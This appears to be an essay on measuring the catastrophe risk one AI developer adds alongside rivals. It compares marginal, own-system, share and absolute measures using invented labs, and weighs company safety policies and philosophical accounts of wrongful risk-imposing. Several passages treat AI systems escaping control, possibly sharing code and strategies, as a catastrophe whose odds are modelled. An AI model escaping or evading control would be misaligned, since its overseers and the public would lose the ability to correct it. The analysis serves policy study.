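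Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of success with Birch's model and a 2% chance with Alder's. If every attacker uses Birch's model, Alder can weaken its safeguards until the chance with its own model is 8% without changing the risk. But if three attackers in ten use Alder's model because it is better known, weakening its safeguards this much raises the average chance of success from 7.6% to 9.4%. Alder's safeguards are still better than Birch's, so it has met OpenAI's last condition, but it has raised the risk by almost a quarter.

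Accidents depend less on anyone's choice of model. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second company that relaxes its precautions exposes its own users to such advice too, so more people are at risk.

Loss of control is the least suitable case for this kind of reasoning, because each badly controlled system is another chance for things to go wrong. Suppose Birch's system has a 1% chance of escaping and Alder's has an independent 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one escapes is about 1.1%. If Alder relaxes its controls until its chance is 0.9%, still slightly lower than Birch's, the total rises to about 1.9%. Escaped systems might also share code and strategies, which could make two escapes more than twice as bad as one.

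The conditions therefore hold best when a person is looking for the least protected model, and worst for the catastrophe that most worries Carlsmith and Häggström. A flaw shared by all the systems would be an exception, but Alder could not tell from Birch's safeguards whether such a flaw existed.

The GovAI brief also warns that, as in the asbestos cases, some courts might hold a company liable even if its own precautions wouldn't have prevented the harm. If a company recognised a danger, installed safeguards and then removed them, it would have trouble claiming that the danger was unforeseeable.

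### Small steps

Even if each company measured its marginal risk correctly, the total risk could still grow gradually, because each company decides that its own increase is small and nobody is responsible for adding up the increases. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water warming. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called it "risk creep".

The bluntest version of this objection is *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter of the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, probably published in April 2026. He was then writing a post every day, usually in an hour or two, as he recalls in *Reflections on InkHaven*. He has since corrected part of *marginal risk is bs*, but two of its arguments are hard to answer.

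A company can reduce the marginal risk of each release without slowing down, by releasing in smaller steps. Suppose the total risk is 2%, and a rule allows any release that adds at most one percentage point to the total at the time. A company can't release a system that adds ten points, but it can release ten systems in succession that each add one point, and reach 12% without breaking the rule.

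The increases also add up across companies. If ten companies each add one percentage point in the same month, the total risk goes from 2% to 12%. A limit on each company's increase doesn't limit the total unless somebody also limits the number of companies and how often each may add that much. Krueger says that one could set a maximum rate at which a company may add risk, but that he hasn't seen anyone propose it.

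A fixed baseline would stop both. If companies had to compare the total risk with its level on a certain date, the first one-point release would use up the whole allowance, and the second would exceed the limit whoever made it. The ten companies would then have to agree on how to divide one point among them, which requires a rule for assigning causal shares. A fixed baseline would also require measuring the total risk to within a point, which nobody can do.

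Krueger's other objections are about what people are morally allowed to do to one another. If a badly run laboratory has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, its conduct doesn't become acceptable when its managers learn that another laboratory is just as bad. But a correct marginal calculation supports Krueger here. If the two laboratories operate independently, the monthly risk is 1.99%, so each adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the 1 point it would add alone. A laboratory's marginal contribution is much smaller than its risk alone only when the two risks overlap heavily, and at 1% they hardly overlap.

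He also argues that there are too few developers for marginal risk to make an unacceptable danger acceptable. With three to ten developers, he reasons, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. If the total were 30% and there were ten developers, each would add 3%, which is more than the 2% that Aaronson would accept from the whole enterprise.

Krueger called this estimate naive in the post itself, and a reader answered it with the case of the three developers who are each likely to get there anyway. Krueger conceded that the risks are overdetermined, and added a footnote saying that his estimate was too high for this reason and because developers use similar technology. But he also notes that more developers mean more competition, and so perhaps more carelessness.

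The concession weakens his arithmetic but not his complaint. A lab's marginal risk falls as its rivals become more dangerous, so if regulators judged labs by marginal risk alone, labs would pass most easily when all their systems were almost certain to fail.

Krueger also calls marginal reasoning anti-cooperative, because the companies should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks. In his reply to the reader, he suggests that if a single project carried a very high chance of extinction, nobody would want to start even the first one. The race would then be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the others do too, so the companies would only need to trust one another. Anthropic also describes the race as a "collective action problem", but its policy is a plan for what to do if others carry on. If, as Carlsmith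 believes, some companies would go ahead regardless, trust among the rest wouldn't be enough.

Another reader objected that people at AI companies don't justify their work by saying that they add only a little risk, and that they think they are improving the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that he was criticising the acceptance of marginal risk as an official concept, not individuals' reasons for their work.

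The reader is right about Carlsmith and the introduction to Anthropic's policy, which both claim that the company may make the world safer. But Anthropic's exception of October 2024 said that the increase in risk would be small, and OpenAI's clause of April 2025 allows an adjustment if the increase isn't meaningful. Both companies had written the argument into their policies, whatever their employees believed.

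Amodei makes a version of the more ambitious claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the chance of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they are willing to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. This is good reason to think a careful company can lower its own-system probability. To show that it also improves humanity's odds, the company would need to estimate how its rivals would behave without it. Anthropic has promised extra reporting that includes a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors', but not an estimate of how much its own progress makes those competitors hurry.

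## Which measure should a constraint against imposing risk use?

Anthropic's old policy limited the risk from its own models, and under its present one the company considers the risk from everyone's models. Someone who believes that companies are morally constrained from imposing risk has to make a similar choice, which depends on why imposing risk is wrong. Philosophers have several answers, mostly worked out for drivers, gunmen and polluters who act alone. The three measures agree when nobody else would cause the harm, so philosophers seldom had to say which one they meant.

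### What is wrong with imposing a risk?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treats rights as side constraints, or limits on the pursuit of any goal. Smith calls him a near-absolutist because he thinks a person may not infringe one right to prevent several other infringements, except perhaps to avert "catastrophic moral horror". A developer who agreed with Nozick couldn't subtract the disasters it prevents at rival developers from the one it might cause. It would consider only what its own system might do, which is what the own-system probability measures.

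*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) notes that Nozick thought risk posed "serious" problems for any theory of natural rights. If rights are absolute and include a right not to bear risks, nobody may drive. Nozick suggested that driving and mining differ from Russian roulette because they have value for society and are a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts this, because a deadly game wouldn't become acceptable just by becoming an established custom. By the same reasoning, the risk an AI company imposes wouldn't become acceptable just because its work had become normal.

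The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected a general right against risk, partly because merely driving past someone would then infringe that person's rights. In one of her cases, a person turns on a stove and accidentally causes a neighbour's death. Thomson says that turning on the stove was permissible, but that the person ought not to have caused the death. In *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Zimmerman argues that these claims can't both be true, and rejects the second.

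If Thomson is right, we could treat causing a death as the basic wrong and a risk as the chance of committing it. Alder's chance of committing that wrong is its own-system probability. If Zimmerman is right, a permissible launch doesn't become wrong because a disaster follows, so we have to judge Alder by how likely disaster was before the launch.

McCarthy defends the right that Thomson rejects. He denies that rights are absolute, so this right does not forbid everything. Someone who will die without a neighbour's medicine may take some while the neighbour is on holiday, but owes compensation afterwards. McCarthy borrows Thomson's principle that a person may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder. A Sunday drive needs very little good to justify it. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent is normally impermissible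 however much good it does.

He measures the burden by how much worse the person's prospects become, multiplying each harm by its probability. A 10% risk of a ten-unit harm is as heavy a burden as a 1% risk of a hundred-unit harm. This fits the counterfactual difference, because if Alder exposes a person to a danger she would have faced from Birch anyway, Alder doesn't make her prospects worse, and there is no burden to outweigh.

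But McCarthy uses causation when he compares two rules for compensation. Under the Direct Payment Rule, anyone who imposes a risk pays for it at once. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, they pay only if the other person suffers the harm *as a result* of the risk, and then they pay for all of it. McCarthy argues that this guarantee fully compensates someone for bearing the risk, because she ends up no worse off whether or not the harm occurs. He prefers the Natural Lottery Rule for most risks because it requires fewer payments and nobody needs to know the probability of harm.

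His two ways of counting give different results when someone else might have caused the same harm. Suppose Alder's system has a 10% chance of harming a woman, Birch's has an independent 90% chance, and each is equally likely to act first if both would fail. Alder raises her chance of being harmed by one percentage point, but under the Natural Lottery Rule it has a 5.5% chance of having to pay. In nine out of eleven cases where Alder pays, Birch's system would have harmed her anyway. So a rule that charges companies for the harm they cause can charge them for much more harm than they add.

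In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk can wrong a person by diminishing her autonomy, even if nothing happens to her and she never finds out. He compares it to setting a trap, which takes away the option of stepping there. He concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who lives and works in a city. If we measure the loss by the options that disappear, we are again measuring a counterfactual difference, since a second trap in the same place removes no further options.

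Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) for the online legal journal Jotwell, raises an objection that applies to AI. Suppose a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge in a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The patient hasn't lost any particular safe option, but he minds the chance of dying. An AI catastrophe would be similar, because nobody could avoid extinction by choosing a safer option. Oberdiek's account therefore gives little reason to use the counterfactual difference here.

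### What can people complain about if their total risk did not rise?

The best argument for using the counterfactual difference appeals to the people at risk, whom the constraint exists to protect. A company that breaks the constraint must wrong at least one of them, and that person must have a complaint. If she would have been in just as much danger without the company, it is hard to say what her complaint is.

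But when Alder and Birch would each build the same system if the other didn't, neither makes a difference to the 20% risk. On this argument, eight billion people face a 20% chance of dying and none of them has a complaint against either company. Yet they would face none of this risk if both companies stopped. We could say that they have a complaint against the pair, as Parfit once thought, but a constraint on the pair doesn't settle what either company should do.

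The right to self-defense is another reason to doubt the argument. McCarthy thinks a person may use proportionate force to stop someone from impermissibly infringing a right. Suppose the victim in the case of the two rival poisoners wakes up just before the first dose. He may surely knock the dose out of the first poisoner's hand, even if this gains him only an hour. If the first poisoner wrongs him only by taking away that hour, it is hard to see why he may use more force than he could to protect an hour of his life.

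The argument is stronger if a company lowers the risk. Careful lab A has an own-system probability of 4% but lowers the total from 30% to 22%, so nobody can complain that she would be safer without it. She might still complain that A could have pressed for a ban on all three labs, or that A never asked her. McCarthy says that even when the good outweighs the burden, a person should seek consent first unless that would be unduly onerous. He adds that asking is often hard because many activities impose tiny risks on a great many people. AI companies can't ask eight billion people individually, but they can ask governments to decide, and a 4% chance of killing everyone justifies far more effort to get consent than the small risk of a car trip does.

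The reduction in total risk is therefore better treated as A's justification for imposing risk than as proof that A imposes none. A imposes a 4% risk and lowers labs B and C's part of the total risk from 30% to 18%. This 12-point good is three times the burden, and the same people receive both. That may or may not be enough, since McCarthy thinks the good probably has to be *much* greater than the burden. If we used the counterfactual difference, A would count as imposing no burden and wouldn't have to justify anything.

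### Does a rival's recklessness help?

A measure must also work when several companies use it at once. In particular, a company shouldn't be able to satisfy a constraint just because its rival becomes more dangerous. For example, if Alder's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whatever happens to Birch's, an increase in the risk from Birch's system shouldn't bring Alder within the constraint.

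| Birch's chance of failure | Total risk | Alder's counterfactual difference (points) | Alder's own-system probability | Alder's equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 55% | 5 | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 90% | 91% | 1 | 5.5% | 45.5% |

The own-system figures again assume that if both systems would fail, each is equally likely to fail first. Here, Alder's Shapley value equals its own-system probability.

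If the constraint allowed each company a counterfactual difference of at most 2 points, Alder would break it when Birch's system was perfectly safe and comply when Birch's was almost certain to kill everyone. The own-system probability falls much less as Birch's risk rises. It can't fall below 5% with one rival, but if there were nine rivals, all certain to fail, Alder's system would have only a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe. An equal share has the opposite fault, since it assigns Alder half of a danger that comes mostly from Birch.

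Only Alder's absolute risk stays at 10% in every row. Using it is close to Petersson's suggestion that we count a shot's tendency to kill even if another bullet kills first. If a constraint is about how a company behaves, absolute risk seems a better basis than the own-system probability, which depends partly on how likely others are to do the damage first.

### Does a cap on each lab limit the total?

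Suppose ten labs each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.9%, but each lab adds less than 0.1 percentage points to it, because the other nine would almost certainly cause a catastrophe anyway. A constraint that caps only the risk each lab adds can therefore allow all ten to proceed, even though catastrophe is almost certain.

It can also reward labs for becoming more dangerous. With ten identical labs and a cap of 2 percentage points for each, all ten comply if each has a failure chance below about 2.5%. They exceed the cap between about 2.5% and 24%, and comply again above 24%, when the total risk is over 93%.

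Own-system probabilities add up to the total, so capping them does limit it. If ten labs each stay below 2%, the total can't exceed 20%. But the limit depends on the number of labs. A cap of 10% per lab would permit the ten labs whose total is 99.9%, and a regulator who wanted to keep the total below 2% would have to lower every lab's cap whenever a new lab joined.

A cap on absolute risk similarly limits the total, because the chance that at least one system fails can't exceed the sum of each system's chance of failing.

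The drawback of an own-system cap is that it may exclude the careful lab. A 2% cap excludes A, at 4%, as well as B and C, at 9% each. If all three obey, there is no risk. If only A obeys, the total rises from 22% to 30%. Nozick would accept this unless the result were horrific enough to count as an exception, but many people will find it perverse that the only lab to respect the constraint makes everyone less safe by doing so.

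A looser cap of 5% would permit A and exclude B and C. But if B and C obeyed and left, A would be certain to win, raising its own-system probability to 10%. A would then break the cap, even though total risk had fallen from 22% to 10%. A met the cap before only because one of its more dangerous rivals might have won instead.

Shapley values also add up to the total, and A's is negative, so a cap on them would limit the total without excluding A. But it would also allow labs that are careful only by comparison. If B and C each had a 90% chance of disaster and A had 50%, A's Shapley value would be 3.7 points. A would be under a 5-point cap even though it had a 20% chance of winning the race and destroying the world.

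### What if a company splits up?

Suppose three systems each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each is equally likely to act first. Alder runs two of them and Birch runs one. Alder then splits into two companies with one system each, and changes nothing else. The total risk is 87.5% before and after the split.

| Measure | Alder as one company | Alder's two halves added together |
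|---|---|---|
| Own-system probability | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Counterfactual difference (points) | 37.5 | 25 |
| Equal share | 43.8% | 58.3% |
| Shapley value (points) | 56.3 | 58.3 |

Only the own-system probability is unaffected. Alder's contribution falls by a third when measured by the counterfactual difference. By the same measure, a company that ran ten such systems and had no rivals would add 99.9 percentage points of risk, but if it split into ten companies, each would add less than 0.1.

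Equal shares discourage splitting, because Alder's two halves together have a larger share than Alder did whole. But the split reduces Birch's share from 43.8% to 29.2%, although Birch's conduct has not changed.

A company can still get around a cap on its own-system probability by splitting in two. If the cap is 30%, Alder exceeds it as one company, but each half complies at 29.2%. A cap on absolute risk has the same problem, because that risk is 75% for the two systems together and 50% for each. So a constraint with a threshold also has to specify when two companies count as one, perhaps when the same people control them.

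McCarthy describes a similar problem with victims. In his example, Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each bear a risk of one in a million. Suppose people have a right only against high risks, and the threshold falls between these two. Smith then infringes a right by using the pond but not by using the river, although the expected number of deaths is one for the river and 0.00001 for the pond. A threshold for each victim lets a polluter avoid the constraint by spreading the risk over more people, just as a threshold for each company lets an owner avoid it by spreading the risk over more companies.

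McCarthy's answer is to have no threshold and to require more good to justify more risk. If that requirement is proportional, Alder gains nothing by splitting, because each half carries half the risk and needs half the justification. This holds for the own-system probability because the halves add up to the whole. With the counterfactual difference, Alder would have to justify only 25 points across the two halves, instead of 37.5.

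Without a threshold, even the smallest risk infringes someone's rights. Smith finds it jarring that a right could be so weak that a wish for toast outweighs it. That worry doesn't apply to a 1% chance of extinction, so a developer can't use it to object to McCarthy's scale.

### Combining the measures

Each measure misses something, so one could require a company to satisfy two of them. For example, a company might be allowed to go ahead only if its own system has at most a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and going ahead doesn't raise the total risk.

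| Case | Own-system probability | Counterfactual difference (points) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with rivals who ignore it | 4% | −8 | Yes |
| A, after frightening its rivals into a 50% chance of disaster | 4% | +4 | No |
| One of ten independent labs that each have a 50% chance of failure | 10% | +0.1 | No |
| A lab that can't win but panics a safe leader into certain disaster | 0% | +100 | No |
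| A lab certain to win, with a 10% chance of disaster instead of its rivals' 30% | 10% | −20 | No |

The first four verdicts seem right. The last is a drawback that comes with keeping a strict constraint, because the rule stops a company from lowering everyone's risk by 20 points.

The requirement not to raise total risk is hard to apply. For A, plausible guesses about the world without it gave differences from −18 to +7 points. A regulator who gave A the benefit of the doubt would approve it, and one who didn't would reject it, so the decision depends almost entirely on who has the burden of proof.

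Oberdiek thinks the risk a person imposes is the one a reasonable person would see from the available evidence, so a company can't escape the constraint by being sincerely overoptimistic. We also can't just look up how often such things go wrong, because the frequency depends on how we classify them. For example, a lab is an AI company, but also a company with an unusually large safety team. He therefore says that people must describe the risks they impose in the gravest way. The risk to a West Virginia coal miner is the one miners face in the mine, not the lower one for everybody in coal country.

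Simons asks how far to take this, since careless miners, or miners who are already ill, face even higher risks. If we also applied it to the world without the company, we would have to assume that A adds 7 points. Almost no developer could pass on that basis, so the rule would in effect be a ban.

Alternatively, we could use different measures for different purposes. The counterfactual difference could guide a choice among permissible options. The own-system probability or absolute risk could determine which options are permissible. Shares could determine how much each developer pays, because the payments have to add up to the cost.

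This isn't inconsistent. As Simons points out, a person can have a duty to compensate others even if he should have acted just as he did, and tort law has such rules for abnormally dangerous activities.

Under the Direct Payment Rule, the companies would have to pay for the risk of extinction beforehand, so somebody would have to estimate the probabilities that McCarthy was glad not to need. If the companies all relied on the same flawed technique, charging each one for the counterfactual difference it made to the risk would raise nothing, whereas charging them equal shares would cover the whole risk.

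The hardest part of such a rule is deciding when a company may break the constraint because doing so would lower the total risk. Requiring the reduction to be large compared with the risk the company imposes would not distinguish between cases that we judge differently. Lab A, the sober bus driver, the drunk bus driver and the poisoner with the weaker dose each impose a third of the risk that the alternative would, so they all lower the risk by twice as much as they impose. But the sober driver needs no excuse, while the drunk driver and the poisoner have one only if there was no safer option.

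So the exception should depend on how large the risk is and on whether anyone could avoid both dangers. A company above the cap would have to show that it lowers the total risk and that it has seriously tried to reach a safer arrangement, such as a binding agreement. Nozick's exception for catastrophic horror doesn't require such an attempt. Without that requirement, every developer that feared its rivals more than itself could use the exception, so the constraint would restrain almost nobody.

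### What if all similar labs stopped?

Another proposal is to compare the actual risk with the risk if every similar lab stopped. The difference is 99.9 percentage points for the ten labs that each have a 50% chance of failure. It is 20 points for the two companies that would each replace the other, so neither could excuse itself by citing the other. This measure shows whether a lab belongs to a group that ought to stop, but not how much each lab contributes, since every lab in the group gets the same figure.

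Oberdiek reaches a similar view from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. According to Simons, Oberdiek judges a risky act by considering what would follow for "any activity with the same risk profile", so as to avoid forbidding too much. Amish farmers may get nothing from cars, but they benefit from a general principle that lets people take comparable risks. Simons suspects that this again relies on adding up different people's benefits, which Oberdiek criticises elsewhere.

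The same reasoning makes the constraint stricter for AI. A principle that allows one company to build a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone allows every company to do so, and if ten companies did, the total risk would be 65%. Someone who might have accepted a 10% risk in return for great benefits could reasonably reject that principle.

However, the result depends on which labs count as similar. Glover objected that we have to describe an act fully before asking "what if everyone did that?" Alder can describe itself as a careful company that builds because a reckless one would otherwise win. If all such companies stopped, only the reckless ones would be left.

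Carlsmith replies to people who say that Anthropic should act on the policy it wants every lab to follow. Some decision theorists think that when other people reason as you do, your choice is evidence of theirs, so you should choose as if for the whole group. Carlsmith accepts this for the sake of argument, but says the group includes only those whose decisions are suitably correlated with yours, which leaves out rivals who would race regardless. He says one could instead follow the policy these rivals would adopt if they had better views, but finds this less natural.

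In the race against reckless Cedar, where the winner stops the others, the total risk was 16.7% with all three companies and 30% with Cedar alone. If Cedar stops too, the risk falls to zero. Alder and Birch should therefore stop only if the chance that Cedar would follow them is more than 44%. Carlsmith's reply is sound if that chance is small.

But the reply also assumes that a careful winner can stop Cedar. If it can't, and the three systems fail independently (10% each for Alder's and Birch's, 30% for Cedar's), the total risk is 43.3% with all three companies and still 30% with Cedar alone. Alder and Birch would then lower the risk by 13.3 percentage points if they both stopped while Cedar continued. If only Alder stopped, the risk would fall by 6.3 points.
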